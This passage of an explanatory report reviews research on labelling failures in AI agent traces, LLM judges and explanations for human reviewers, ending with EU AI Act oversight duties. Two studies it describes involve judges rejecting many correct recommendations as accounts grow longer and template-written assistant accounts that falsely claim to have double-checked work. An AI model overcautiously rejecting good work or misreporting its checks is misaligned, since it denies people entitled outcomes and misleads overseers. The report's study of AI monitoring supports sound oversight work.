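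*AgentGUI* (2026) comes closer to measuring what people understand. Eight participants answered questions about research agents' traces, such as what the agent had produced and how to debug the run. They got 93% right with a new interface for viewing traces and 80% with an existing dashboard. The study was small, and most questions were about information in the trace rather than whether the agent had made a mistake. An airline would also need to know whether its staff could use such a tool to spot the missing bag before the customer reached the airport.

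## How accurately failures in agent traces can be labelled

Before an airline acts on a label such as "state tracking", it needs to know how often such labels are right and whether they point to the correct step. In TRAIL, the best-known test of this, Deshpande and colleagues had people mark every error they could find in 148 agent traces, then measured how many of those errors language models could find.

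### What people found in 148 traces

Most of the traces came from agents that answered questions by searching the web, and about 30 came from an agent that fixed bugs in software. Deshpande and colleagues gave the bug-fixing agent extra restrictions, such as a limit on the length of printouts, to provoke more errors. The annotators chose from 20 categories in three groups:

| Group | Categories |
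|---|---|
| Reasoning | Invented statements, invented tool results, poor searches, misread tool results, misunderstood problems, wrong choice of tool, formatting errors, ignored instructions |
| System execution | Wrong tool descriptions, faulty setup, rate limits, failed logins, server errors, missing resources, exhausted resources, timeouts |
| Planning and coordination | Lost context, needless repetition of tool calls, drifting from the goal, badly organised subtasks |

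The annotators found 841 errors, an average of between five and six per trace. Formatting errors and ignored instructions accounted for 353 of them (42%), and the annotators rated about 44% of these as low-impact. System errors were rare, but a failed login can end a run.

The paper reports high agreement between annotators, but the figures come from reviewers checking existing labels, not from people labelling the same trace independently. The reviewers checked 63 traces and changed the labels on 5.3% of records in the search traces and 5.6% in the coding traces, or about 62 of 1,141 records overall. Most records contain no error, and each blank record left blank counts as agreement. If errors were as common as in the whole dataset, where 29% of records have one, about 330 of the reviewed records contained an error. The 62 changes equal nearly a fifth of that number. This estimate is rough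 because the paper's record counts are not fully consistent.

Annotating and checking a trace took nearly two hours, so few companies could label more than a small sample this way.

### How many of the errors models found

Deshpande and colleagues gave eight models the raw traces and asked them for the category and location of each error. The table shows the results for five of these models on the search traces. The last column counts an error only if the model got both the category and location right.

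| Judge | Category (F1) | Location | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.389 | 54.6% | 18.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.337 | 37.2% | 10.0% |
| o3 | 0.296 | 53.5% | 9.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.254 | 20.4% | 4.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.218 | 10.7% | 2.8% |

On the coding traces, the best model identified both the location and the type correctly for only 5.0% of the errors. These traces averaged more than 600,000 tokens, and three of the eight models couldn't process them. Accuracy tended to fall as traces got longer. More reasoning helped at least with location, as o3 found 33.1% of the locations at its lowest reasoning setting and 53.5% at its highest.

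Nearly every model scored zero on "Context Handling Failures", the category that includes the error of the agent that printed a tool's whole output despite a 500-character limit. To detect this error, a judge has to connect an action to an instruction that may be many pages earlier. Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better at detecting that an agent had drifted from its goal, with an F1 of 0.70.

The judges also rated each whole trace for qualities such as reliability and planning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ratings correlated with people's ratings at 0.74 on the search traces, the highest of any model, although it located only a fifth of the errors. A judge may therefore help choose which runs a person should read, even if it can't locate most of the errors in them.

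### An early mistake and a late symptom

The annotators in TRAIL marked every error, but many studies ask for only one failure per run. They then need a rule for choosing it. Song, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Aegis*, discuss an airline customer who asks an agent to change tomorrow's flight to the cheapest option. Suppose the run goes as follows:

| Step | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Mistypes the customer's ID, gets an error message and corrects it |
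| 2 | Retrieves two bookings and mistakes next month's flight for tomorrow's |
| 3 | Finds the cheapest alternative to next month's flight |
| 4 | Tries to change that booking, but the tool refuses because the ticket doesn't allow changes |
| 5 | Tells the customer that tomorrow's flight can't be changed |

The agent went wrong when it chose the booking. The search at step 3 and the booking tool both worked correctly. Someone investigating the customer's complaint would probably notice the refusal at step 4 first and suspect the tool, but labelling the refusal as the error would send the airline's engineers to the wrong part of the system.

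Song and colleagues divide a task into small subtasks and label the first one that fails. They ignore slips that the agent corrects without affecting the outcome, so they would skip the mistyped ID and label step 2. TRAIL's annotators would also mark the false statement at step 5, and perhaps the mistyped ID as a low-impact error.

AgentScope, the diagnostic tool presented in *Diagnosing with Insights*, looks for the decisive error, meaning the failure whose consequences best explain the bad outcome. In this run that is also step 2, but the decisive error can come long after the first mistake. The paper describes a real trace from Who&When, a public collection of 184 failed runs. A browsing agent was collecting information about series, such as ratings and numbers of seasons, and at step 4 it returned only a page of search results. Who&When's annotators marked this as the mistake, although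 the agent could still have opened one of the results. By steps 11 and 15, it was repeatedly clicking the same page and seeing the same view, even after a coordinating agent gave it more precise instructions. The run ended when a content filter blocked one of the coordinating agent's requests.

The paper argues that the loop mattered more than the incomplete search. This is plausible, but nobody can confirm it by reading the trace. A better test would be to restart the run just before the loop, make the agent open a different page and see whether it finishes the task. Even without the loop, the content filter might have stopped the run.

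Each rule suits a different use. Labelling only the first failure or the decisive one gives engineers a place to start, but it can hide a second, unrelated fault that will still cause errors after they fix the first. Labelling every error exposes both faults, but one wrong booking then counts as several errors. An airline that compares labels from month to month needs to use the same rule each time.

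### Newer models and a more structured method

AgentScope divides up the judge's task to make it easier. It first turns the trace into a graph in which each step has a stated purpose, an action and a result. It then runs a separate check for each of ten failure types. To detect an "Action Mismatch", for example, a language model compares the purpose of the previous step with the tool the agent called and the inputs it used. The checks can produce several candidates, and a final call to the model chooses the decisive one.

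*Diagnosing with Insights* compares AgentScope with two simpler methods. One gives a model the whole trace at once, and the other gives it the trace step by step. The table gives the share of runs in which each method chose exactly the right step without access to the solution to the agent's task. AgentErrata is a set of 303 traces created for the paper.

| Test and judge | Whole trace | Step by step | AgentScope |
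|---|---|---|---|
| AgentErrata, GPT-5.1 | 3.3% | 1.3% | 31.4% |
| AgentErrata, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.7% | 17.8% | 35.0% |
| Who&When (automatically built agents), GPT-5.1 | 21.4% | 25.4% | 25.4% |
| Who&When (automatically built agents), DeepSeek-V3.2 | 27.0% | 34.1% | 36.5% |
| Who&When (hand-built agents), GPT-5.1 | 3.5% | 24.1% | 22.4% |
| Who&When (hand-built agents), DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.6% | 15.5% | 25.9% |

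AgentScope's large advantage is on AgentErrata, which was made by planting a failure in each of a set of successful runs. This is a good way to know which error was decisive, because the original run succeeded. But the planted failures come from the same ten types that AgentScope checks for, so the test favours AgentScope. On Who&When, GPT-5.1 did about as well with the simpler step-by-step method, partly because Who&When usually marks the first mistake, while AgentScope looks for the decisive one.

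The paper's highest figure for AgentScope is 77.8%, where an answer counts as correct if it is within three steps of the marked one. By that standard, GPT-5.1 reached 79.4% on the same traces just by reading the whole trace with the solution. Being within three steps may be good enough for a person who will read the surrounding steps anyway, but not for a program that has to restart the agent at the right point.

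The type of failure was easier to identify than the step where it occurred. On AgentErrata, AgentScope's predictions included the correct type in 42% to 46% of runs, compared with 18% to 21% for a judge given the whole trace and the list of types. With GPT-4o, AgentScope identified the correct type in 43.6% of runs but the correct step in only 30.0%, so in at least one run in eight it identified the type but not the step.

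The judges in this comparison date from 2024 and 2025, and newer models may do better. However, GPT-5.1 was often no better than GPT-4o at locating failures, which suggests that newer models won't automatically improve on older ones. AgentScope also takes time, about 25 seconds for a four-step trace and more than 12 minutes for one with 120 steps.

### Labelling debates between models

*Diagnosing with Insights* requires one failure label per run, but a debate between several models can fail in many ways at once. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* covers 3,211 failed debates. The models first answered a question separately, then read one another's answers and could revise their own, usually for up to five rounds. As with the agent traces, models that labelled whole debates directly did poorly on detailed categories.

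The paper's alternative begins with a summary card for each debate. A small model, GPT-5.4-nano, records how each participant's answer changed, which errors appeared in which round, and the text that shows them. It then writes three to eight short tags with evidence, and a separate step matches the tags to a fixed list of categories. A tag that fits no category stays unmatched, which avoids forcing an unusual error into the nearest one.

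Three people labelled each of 200 failed debates, and the researchers combined their labels into a reference. The structured method reached an F1 of 0.91 on the six broad categories and 0.84 on the detailed ones. The researchers measured the annotators' agreement with one another using the Jaccard index, which divides the number of labels two people share by the number that either of them used. The annotators scored 0.82 and 0.73, which is equivalent to an F1 of about 0.90 and 0.84. The method therefore agreed with the reference about as well as the annotators agreed with one another.

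That is much better than the results on TRAIL, but the task was easier in some ways. The judge didn't have to find the exact record, or decide whether a debate had failed, since all of them had. The F1 score also gives most weight to common labels, so a method can score well overall and still miss most cases of a rare type. Two of the detailed labels, "Premature consensus" and "Persistent wrong framing after correction", each applied to about 60% of the debates.

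Labels can also change when a judge repeats its work. In a separate part of the study, another model checked 304 debates for premature consensus twice, using nearly the same definition each time. Its two sets of labels matched on 81% of the debates, a kappa of 0.62. When it found the error both times, it placed the start in the same round of the debate 81% of the time.

Of 500 debates that reached the right answer, 91% also contained at least one error. Reasoning mistakes appeared in 35% of both successful and failed debates, but persistent wrong framing appeared in 8% of successes and 60% of failures. Some of that gap may come from the method, because the judge knew that the failed debates had failed but didn't know the outcome of the successful ones. Still, as in the airline runs, a labelled error alone is weak evidence that a run failed.

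### When more detail makes a judge reject good work

A company may also use a judge to decide whether to accept an agent's work. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested how the account that comes with the work affects this decision. In one task, a user wanted a French restaurant in Nashville with low prices, good food and good service. Five LLM judges saw the candidate restaurants, customer reviews and an assistant's recommendation, which was either correct or broke one requirement. When the recommendation was wrong, one of the reviews always revealed the error.

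Chen and colleagues varied the assistant's account of its work and whether each review had a label naming the restaurant it described. The account was absent, short or detailed, or it added a claim that the assistant had double-checked a particular requirement. This claim was false when the recommendation was wrong. They wrote these accounts from templates, so the accounts weren't execution traces of anything an agent had done.

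Despite the false claims, the judges caught at least 99% of the wrong recommendations at every level of detail, but three of them rejected many more of the correct ones as the account got longer. The table shows the share of correct recommendations that each judge rejected. The last two columns give the results with labelled reviews.

| Judge | No account | Most elaborate account | No account, labelled reviews | Most elaborate account, labelled reviews |
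|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 58% | 96% | 25% | 65% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 53% | 75% | 26% | 54% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37% | 58% | 5% | 30% |

Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were steadier than the other judges, but they still rejected many correct recommendations. Without labels on the reviews, the share they rejected rose from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37%, respectively. The study couldn't distinguish these increases from chance.

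Without labels on the reviews, about 60% of the mistaken rejections cited the difficulty of telling which restaurant a review described, and with labels none did. But rejections still rose with the length of the account. Many of the remaining mistaken rejections treated a requirement as broken because no review confirmed that it was met. Detailed accounts contain more claims, which seems to give these judges more reasons for doubt.

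The judge's stated confidence may not help an overseer spot these mistakes. Qwen3-Next-80B's stated confidence averaged 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 94.9 when it correctly accepted one.

Chen and colleagues calculate that for 1,000 recommendations, half of them wrong, a detailed account without labelled reviews would prevent about seven missed errors but cause about 105 more mistaken rejections. The added caution would be worthwhile only if a missed error did at least 15 times as much harm as a mistaken rejection. This could be true of medical records, but probably not of restaurants. The study covered only 19 restaurant tasks with visible evidence, so a detailed account might have a different effect when the error is hidden.

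An airline could test its own judge in a similar way, using a few dozen agent runs that staff have confirmed as correct. It should give the judge tool results labelled with the booking they belong to, and try leaving out the agent's claims that it checked its work.

### How far the lists of failures overlap

Even an accurate label is hard to interpret without the list of categories it comes from. The table matches some failures to the categories in TRAIL, AgentScope and Aegis. The matches are approximate because they rely on the published definitions.

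| Failure | TRAIL | AgentScope | Aegis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreads which booking is tomorrow's | Tool Output Misinterpretation | Wrong Context or Context Miss | Tool Output Processing Failure |
| Breaks an airline rule | Instruction Non-compliance | Instruction Unfollowing | Domain Rule Violation |
| Ignores the customer's choice of seat | Instruction Non-compliance | Instruction Unfollowing | User Instruction Following Failure |
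| Keeps repeating the same search | Resource Abuse | Step Loop | Resource Exhaustion, if it reaches the limit |
| Gets a server error from a tool | Service Errors | Execution Failure | No direct match |

The lists agree fairly well on what can go wrong, but they group the failures differently. TRAIL separates several kinds of technical fault that AgentScope combines. Aegis separates failures to follow the airline's rules from failures to follow the customer's wishes because they need different repairs. Software can check a fixed rule, but the airline can't program every customer's request in advance.

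MAST, an earlier list by Cemri and colleagues, groups failures of multi-agent systems into poor system design, poor coordination between agents and weak checking of the result. *Diagnosing with Insights* didn't use MAST's traces for testing because they are labelled with the types of failure but not the steps where they occurred. A label such as "weak checking" may be correct for a whole run, but an engineer may still have to read hundreds of steps to find the failure.

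Counts from different lists of failure types aren't comparable, as with the lists for single answers. The debate study found failures to recover from errors in 95% of its failed debates, but TRAIL has no such category and would record the original errors instead.

### Whether labels lead to repairs

Aegis provides the most direct evidence on this question. Song and colleagues labelled 142 failed runs from five kinds of work, including airline bookings, online retail and medical records. They then changed the tools and databases around the agent according to the type of failure:

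| Failure | Change |
|---|---|
| Missed information it needed | Show the agent more of what is available |
| Lost track of its position in the system | State each change explicitly in the tool's reply |
| Miscalculated or misranked results | Let software do the calculation |
| Broke a rule | Let software check the rule |
| Ran out of steps | Combine tool calls that usually follow one another |
| Ignored the user's instructions | No direct change available |

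Song and colleagues sometimes had to split a step in two to choose the right fix. For example, an airline agent that wrongly changes a booking may have misjudged whether the ticket allowed the change or entered the wrong details. Software that checks the ticket rules would prevent the first error but not the second.

Song and colleagues designed the changes using 30 tasks of each kind and tested them on another 20. Success rates rose by 6.7% to 12.5% on average with GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o3, and the cost of running the models fell by 7.1% to 17.7%. Testing on separate tasks makes it less likely that the changes only fixed failures the researchers had already seen. But with 20 test tasks of each kind, one extra success raises the rate by five percentage points, so the results for any single kind are uncertain.

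These gains show that repairs based on labels can work, but not how much the labels contributed, because an experienced engineer might have moved calculations into software without labelling any traces. To find out, researchers would have to give one team the labelled failures and another only the raw traces, then compare the agents' success rates after both teams' repairs.

The debate study shows the risk of choosing a repair from the labels alone. Errors in using tools and evidence were about as common in successful debates (39%) as in failed ones (38%), while reaching agreement too early was much more common in the failures. Giving the models access to relevant documents reduced the failure rate on two sets of questions from 74.6% to 36.4%, and premature consensus fell as well. Hierarchies, assigned roles and larger teams didn't significantly reduce premature consensus, but an overseer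 who relied on the label frequencies would probably have chosen to reorganise the discussion in ways like these. The models may have agreed too early because they had nothing to check their answers against.

The researchers also trained a program to predict some errors one round before they began. For premature consensus, it caught 69% of the affected debates, and 60% of its warnings were correct. They suggest making the models check their evidence after such a warning, but they haven't tested whether this would lead to more correct answers.

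## Telling content moderators which rule was broken

A failure label often goes to a person who decides what to do with a single reply or post. Social media companies employ many such people, called moderators, to judge whether posts break the company's rules. Researchers have tested whether explanations help moderators decide faster or more accurately, and what happens when the explanation is wrong.

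### The rule or the words that break it

*Explainability and Hate Speech* (Calabrese, Neves and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 25 experienced professional moderators at Snapchat. Each moderator judged whether 2,400 posts broke the platform's policy, 800 in each of three settings. In the first setting, they saw only the post. In the second, they also saw a generic explanation, which described the rule that the post supposedly broke and was the same for every post that broke that rule. In the third, they saw a structured explanation, which highlighted words in the post and tagged their role in the violation. In "immigrants are parasites", for example, "immigrants" has the tags "target" and "protected characteristic", and "are parasites" has the tag "dehumanising comparison".

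Neither the rule text nor the tags are a full failure-type description. The rule text doesn't include the evidence. The tags do, but the moderator has to recall the rule. The table compares each with seeing only the post.

| Explanation | Average change in time per post | Moderators who got faster | Moderators who got slower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule text (generic) | +0.02 seconds | 5 | 7 |
| Tagged words (structured) | −1.34 seconds | 9 | 3 |

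The rule text had no measurable effect on speed, probably because these moderators already knew the policy. The tags reduced the average decision time of 18.14 seconds by 7.4%, which saves about 22 minutes over 1,000 posts. Accuracy didn't change significantly with either explanation.

People had written the tags in advance. Calabrese and colleagues didn't use a program to produce the explanations because the best one available had an F1 score of only 53%. The result therefore shows the effect that mostly correct explanations could have, and a moderation system available then would probably have saved less time.

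The order of the settings also affected the results. All three moderators who got slower with the tags had started with that setting, perhaps because they were still getting used to the posts. Nearly half of the moderators said the posts differed from the ones they usually review. The order shouldn't distort the average much, because each setting came first for about a third of the moderators.

In a survey afterwards, 21 of the 25 moderators preferred the tags. Fifteen said they had used the tags consistently, but only two said this about the rule text. Most looked at the rule text only when in doubt. Some pointed out that they still had to read the whole post for context.

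The experiment had no condition with highlighting alone, so it can't show whether the time saved came from pointing to the words, which is all token attribution does, or from naming what was wrong with them.

The posts also came from people, so the result applies to language models only by analogy. The evidence for hate speech is often in the post itself, but the kettle reply looks harmless until someone compares it with the refund policy. Support staff who don't know every policy might therefore find the rule text more useful than Snapchat's moderators did.

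### Highlights made by a model

In *Hate Explained*, Carvallo, Mendoza and colleagues (2025) tested model-generated highlights. They recruited 100 native English speakers through Clickworker, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each person judged whether or not each of about 63 posts was hate speech. Five senior moderators had chosen the posts, keeping only those on which at least four agreed.

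A small language model, trained on tags from GPT-4o, added the highlights. Intent highlights marked hostile wording, such as a threat or an insult, and group highlights marked mentions of a social group. Other settings used random highlights for comparison.

| What people saw | Accuracy | Usefulness rating (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| No highlights | 67% | – |
| Intent highlights | 79% | 3.81 |
| Random intent highlights | 66% | 2.69 |
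| Group highlights | 68% | 3.46 |
| Random group highlights | 64% | 2.54 |

A classifier working alone was right 70% of the time, and people with intent highlights outperformed it by nine percentage points. The 12.9% given in the abstract is the relative improvement.

Intent highlights raised accuracy by 12 percentage points but increased the average decision time from 27 to 33 seconds. At Snapchat, the tags saved time and left accuracy unchanged. Experience may explain the difference. The professionals would usually have noticed the offending words anyway, while the highlights may have given less experienced reviewers something new to consider.

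Group highlights hardly improved accuracy, although people rated them as fairly useful. Hate speech usually mentions a group, but so do many harmless posts. If a classifier relies heavily on group names, a faithful token attribution will highlight those names, which may do little to help the person checking its decision.

### When the advice is wrong

Random highlights, one kind of bad advice, increased the average decision time to 38 seconds and left accuracy about the same as with no highlights. People gave them low ratings, so many had probably noticed that they were unhelpful, which is harder to do when a mistake is plausible.

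Calabrese and colleagues planted more plausible mistakes in the Snapchat experiment. A tenth of the posts were harmless but had explanations that presented them as violations. One of these posts was "Women like me are scum? Shut up". Its false explanation omitted the correct tag, which marks "Shut up" as a sign that the writer rejects the insult, so the post appeared to attack women. Another tenth did break the policy but had a wrong tag.

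The explanations had no significant effect on accuracy for either group of posts. For the second group, this isn't very informative, because a moderator who believed the wrong tag would still have reached the right verdict. The result for the harmless posts is better evidence that the moderators resisted false explanations. Their overall accuracy is less informative, because a moderator who always answered "violation" would have been right about the 90% of posts that broke the policy. Without explanations, the moderators' scores ranged from 73% to 92%. Some of their apparent mistakes may be errors in the dataset's crowdsourced labels.

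People who don't know the rules well may be easier to mislead. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary users reporting illegal posts. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to let people make such reports and give their reasons. The researchers recruited 450 people in Germany through Prolific, a website for finding study participants, and showed each of them 12 posts, two of them illegal, on an imitation social network. They had used ChatGPT to turn German court cases into fictional posts, such as one calling for foreigners to be driven out. To report a post, participants had to choose the law it broke from a list modelled on Facebook's reporting form.

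One third of the participants had no help. Another third saw one suggested law, already highlighted, with a short reason. The rest saw arguments for and against several laws, with none selected in advance. Everyone with help received correct advice on one illegal post and wrong advice on the other. In the version with arguments, the wrong law had the stronger supporting arguments.

| | Single suggestion | Arguments for and against |
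|---|---|---|
| Chose the right law when the advice was right | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| Chose the right law when the advice was wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |
| Median time when the advice was right | 204 seconds | 236 seconds |

Wrong advice lowered accuracy by about 41 percentage points with a single suggestion and by eight with arguments. When the advice was right, accuracy was slightly higher with the single suggestion, but the difference could be due to chance. If that difference is real, showing arguments leads to more correct reports when the advice is wrong more than about 14% of the time.

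The most harmful mistakes were suggestions close to the correct law, such as suggesting the law on incitement to crime when the post broke the law on incitement to hatred. Suggestions of irrelevant laws did the least harm, and the arguments made less difference in those cases. An overseer should therefore worry most about labels that are almost right.

The experiment doesn't show exactly why the arguments helped. People may have followed the single suggestion partly because it was already highlighted. In the other version, many laws had only minimal or placeholder arguments, which may have helped participants narrow the list. The two illegal posts were also variants of the same case, so someone who first saw correct advice could have reused the answer. Wrong advice might have a larger effect when people can't do this. Sekwenz and colleagues compared accuracy only between the two groups that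 received help, so their results don't show whether a single suggestion is better than none.

Choosing the right law didn't lead participants to write better reasons. Two trained raters scored the reasons, and the scores didn't differ reliably between the three groups. According to the abstract, a single suggestion "can degrade" these reasons compared with reporting alone. The average ratings were actually slightly lower for people who had no help, though this difference could be due to chance.

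Longer explanations may not protect people from a model's mistakes either. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people relied on an AI's predictions more often when the predictions came with explanations. Their accuracy didn't meaningfully change, and an exploratory analysis suggests that much of the added reliance was on incorrect predictions. Calabrese and colleagues also cite Wang and colleagues, who warned in a 2023 study that wrong explanations could persuade crowdworkers to change their minds about whether a post was hateful.

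### How a rule label can be wrong

A label can quote a real rule and a real passage and still be wrong. Suppose the shop's rule is "Do not promise a refund after 30 days," and the assistant writes, "Some shops give refunds after 45 days, but we can't." The reply mentions late refunds but doesn't promise one, so it doesn't break the rule.

Exceptions and conditions cause other mistakes. If the shop accepts returns of faulty goods for a year, the promise of a refund after 45 days is correct for a kettle that never worked. If the shop also requires the assistant to hand over to a person whenever a customer reports an injury, a reply about a burn could break that rule even if its advice on refunds is correct.

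*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models handle such cases. Grok 4.1 wrote the test's 1,000 fictional conversations between users and chatbots, so the test concerns the outputs of language models directly. Each conversation comes with three policies. The first has about 16 rules that a judge can apply separately. The second adds exceptions and conditional rules, bringing the total to about 29. The third has about 33 rules that use invented concepts, so a model has to learn the policy from the text instead of relying on its training. For each policy, the model must list every rule the chatbot broke, usually between five and seven. The table shows how often the list was exactly right.

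| Model | Separate rules | Exceptions and conditions | Invented concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.1% | 30.4% | 13.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| Grok 4.3 | 52.7% | 19.3% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 41.0% | 30.2% | 13.1% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |

The last is an open OpenAI model designed to check text against a policy the user supplies. The paper calls GPT-5.5 the best performer because it had the highest average on a measure that allows some mistakes. Claude Opus 4.7 produced more exact lists on the first and third kinds of policy. Newer models may do better than any of these.

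Exact matching is a strict test, because one missing or extra rule makes the whole list wrong. Zhang and colleagues therefore also measured what share of the rules in either the model's list or the correct list appeared in only one of them. For GPT-5.5, this share was 10.3% with separate rules, 15.3% with exceptions and conditions, and 30.8% with invented concepts. Most of its labels for ordinary rules were therefore right, but nearly half of its lists still contained at least one mistake.

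The correct answers are somewhat uncertain. Three language models voted on each label, and experts reviewed only a sample of the labels, agreeing with more than 90% of those. The researchers removed the disputed cases found in that review. They didn't measure how well people do on the same task. The scores leave out conversations that a model refused to judge, and GPT-5.5 refused to judge 7.9% of the conversations.

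GPT-5.5 often matched keywords without checking what the rule covered. This caused 54% of a sample of its failures in which the conversation clearly showed whether the rule had been broken. One rule prohibited a chatbot from suggesting that an AI could qualify as a co-author because of how much text it had written. The chatbot said that some people might argue for giving an AI credit, but that most academic guidelines don't allow it to be a co-author. GPT-5.5 flagged this as a violation, although the chatbot was reporting someone else's view and went on to reject it. The false explanation of the "Shut up" post contained a similar mistake.

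Other failures came from ignoring a word that limited the rule. One rule prohibited exact deadlines for deleting biometric data, such as fingerprints. The chatbot suggested deleting the data "after the event, perhaps", and GPT-5.5 counted this as an exact deadline. This kind of mistake caused 58% of GPT-5.5's sampled failures on rules that were related to the conversation but didn't apply. In failures involving exceptions, the most common mistake was applying an exception when the conversation didn't meet its conditions.

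These labels resemble the near misses that misled people in the reporting experiment. The topic is right and the highlighted words appear in the text, so a reviewer should check who is making the statement, whether they accept or reject it, and whether every condition in the rule applies.

Asking the model about one rule at a time, along with the exceptions or conditions that affect it, can also help. On policies with exceptions and conditions, this raised GPT-5.5's share of exact lists from 35.3% to 51.5%, and GPT-OSS-Safeguard-120B's from 2.0% to 42.3%. But on separate rules, GPT-5.5's share fell from 54.0% to 47.8%. The method also needs a query for every rule, and someone must first work out which exceptions belong to which rule.

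### Highlights on answers from language models

There is less evidence on whether highlights help people catch a language model's errors. In the closest controlled test, from *HoT* (2025), 63 students each checked ten answers to arithmetic or reading questions. Some answers had highlights on the facts they used from the question, and others had the highlights removed. The students checked answers faster with highlights, but this helps only if they still reject the wrong ones. *HoT* cites a 2019 study by Ramírez and colleagues in which good highlights saved people time and effort when sorting texts, but poor ones made them less accurate.

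The model in *HoT* added the highlights while writing its answer, so they also weren't attribution scores. They show which facts the model presented as relevant, but other parts of the question may have influenced the answer more. The FeatureSHAP survey did use attribution scores, but it had no comparison group without highlights.

The Snapchat experiment provides the strongest controlled evidence on how failure-type descriptions affect reviewers' decisions, but it used posts written by people. The translation study in which annotators revised earlier error marks is closer to checking a model, although it didn't compare those marks with attribution scores.

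A brief search found no experiment that compared token highlights with failure-type descriptions on the same language model errors, but researchers could adapt the design of *AI Knows Best?* (2025). In that study, people labelled tutoring data with an AI's help, and the researchers varied whether its suggestions included highlighting and whether they included written reasoning. They separately measured how often people followed wrong suggestions and how often they ignored right ones and made a mistake. The shop could run a similar test by giving staff the same mix of correct and faulty replies with attribution scores, failure-type descriptions, both or neither. Some explanations would need to be plausible but wrong, such as a label that cites the 30-day rule for a faulty kettle.

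## What European law asks an explanation to do

When a company uses an AI system to make decisions about people, European law gives duties to the company, its supplier and the staff who supervise the system, and rights to the people affected. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, contains most of these rules, and data protection law adds another. Neither law mentions SHAP or prescribes a list of failure types, so companies must work out which kind of explanation would satisfy each duty.

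### A degree the software didn't recognise

In an invented example, a company is hiring a payroll accountant and requires a bachelor's degree in accounting or finance. Its screening software uses a language model to read each CV and report whether the applicant meets the requirements. Marta's CV lists a "licencjat", the Polish bachelor's degree, in accounting. The software reports, "No bachelor's degree. Requirement not met." A recruiter reads the report and rejects her.

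The failure-type description is short. The report makes a false statement about the CV, because it denies that Marta has the required degree and the CV lists one. For an attribution, someone measures the log probability of "not met" minus that of "met" for several versions of the CV:

| Version of the CV | Preference for "not met" |
|---|---|
| As submitted | 1.2 |
| Line with the degree deleted | 1.4 |
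| "Licencjat" replaced with "Bachelor's degree" | −2.6 |
| Marta's name replaced with an English one | 1.1 |

The line with the degree gets a score of −0.2, so it counted only slightly in her favour. Replacing one word makes "met" about 13 times as probable as "not met", while changing her name makes almost no difference. The model apparently gave little weight to a degree with a Polish title.

The AI Act calls the company that develops such software the provider and the company that uses it the deployer. The relevant duties apply to high-risk systems, and Annex III lists hiring as a high-risk use. A provider can avoid the high-risk label if its system poses no significant risk, but it must document why. The European Commission's guidelines on this classification were still a draft in July 2026, according to *Next stop on the digital omnibus*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss.

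| Duty | Who must comply | Date for hiring software |
|---|---|---|
| Design for human oversight (AI Act, Article 14) | Provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Oversight and monitoring in use (Article 26) | Deployer | 2 December 2027 |
| Monitoring after sale (Article 72) | Provider | 2 August 2026 |
| Reports of serious incidents (Article 73) | Provider | 2 August 2026 |
| Explanation of a decision (Article 86) | Deployer | 2 August 2026 |
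| Information about automated decisions (data protection law) | Whoever controls the data, here the employer | 25 May 2018 |

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the first two dates from August 2026. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, Articles 14 and 26 apply from 2 August 2028.

The dates for Articles 72, 73 and 86 are not entirely certain. The Omnibus left them unchanged but postponed the rules that define a high-risk system to December 2027. It also exempts systems already in use before the high-risk rules start, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A literal reading would make it hard for Marta to demand an explanation under the AI Act in October 2026, though this is an inference from the text and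 a court might read it differently. Her rights under data protection law don't depend on these dates.

### Helping the recruiter notice the mistake

Article 14 of the AI Act, in the amended text published by the AI Act Service Desk, requires providers to build high-risk systems that people can oversee effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. They must also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The article directs providers to consider "the interpretation tools and methods available", which could include token attribution, but it doesn't name or require a specific method of explanation.

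Attribution might even make this mistake harder to notice. If the software highlighted the words that most favoured "not met", the recruiter would look at those words. The line with the degree, which shows that the report is wrong, would have almost no colour because it hardly influenced the report.

A failure-type description would show the recruiter the mistake immediately, but a person or a program has to find the mistake first. The provider could add a second model to check each report against the CV, though such checkers miss errors and raise false alarms. A simpler design would show the requirement next to the CV's whole education section whenever the software reports a missing qualification, so that the recruiter could compare them.

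Neither explanation of Marta's report shows how often the software overlooks foreign degrees. The recruiter needs this information to understand the system's limits, and it has to come from tests on many CVs. Relying on the software is also a problem, since a single wrong suggestion misled many people in the experiment on reporting illegal posts. The online guide *EU AI Act human oversight* points out that Article 26 requires the employer to ensure that overseers have competence, training, authority and support. A recruiter who has 30 seconds for each CV, or who needs a manager's permission to overrule the software, may not benefit much from either explanation.

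### Counting mistakes that nobody complains about

Article 26 also requires the deployer to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions and to pass relevant information to the provider. The deployer must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months if it controls them. Under Article 72, the provider has to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life.

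The mistakes that employers discover in hiring software are a biased sample. An interviewer may find out that the software credited an applicant with a degree she doesn't have. But if the software overlooks a degree, the company rejects the applicant and never sees her again. To find such mistakes, the employer has to recheck some of the rejections, preferably a random sample.

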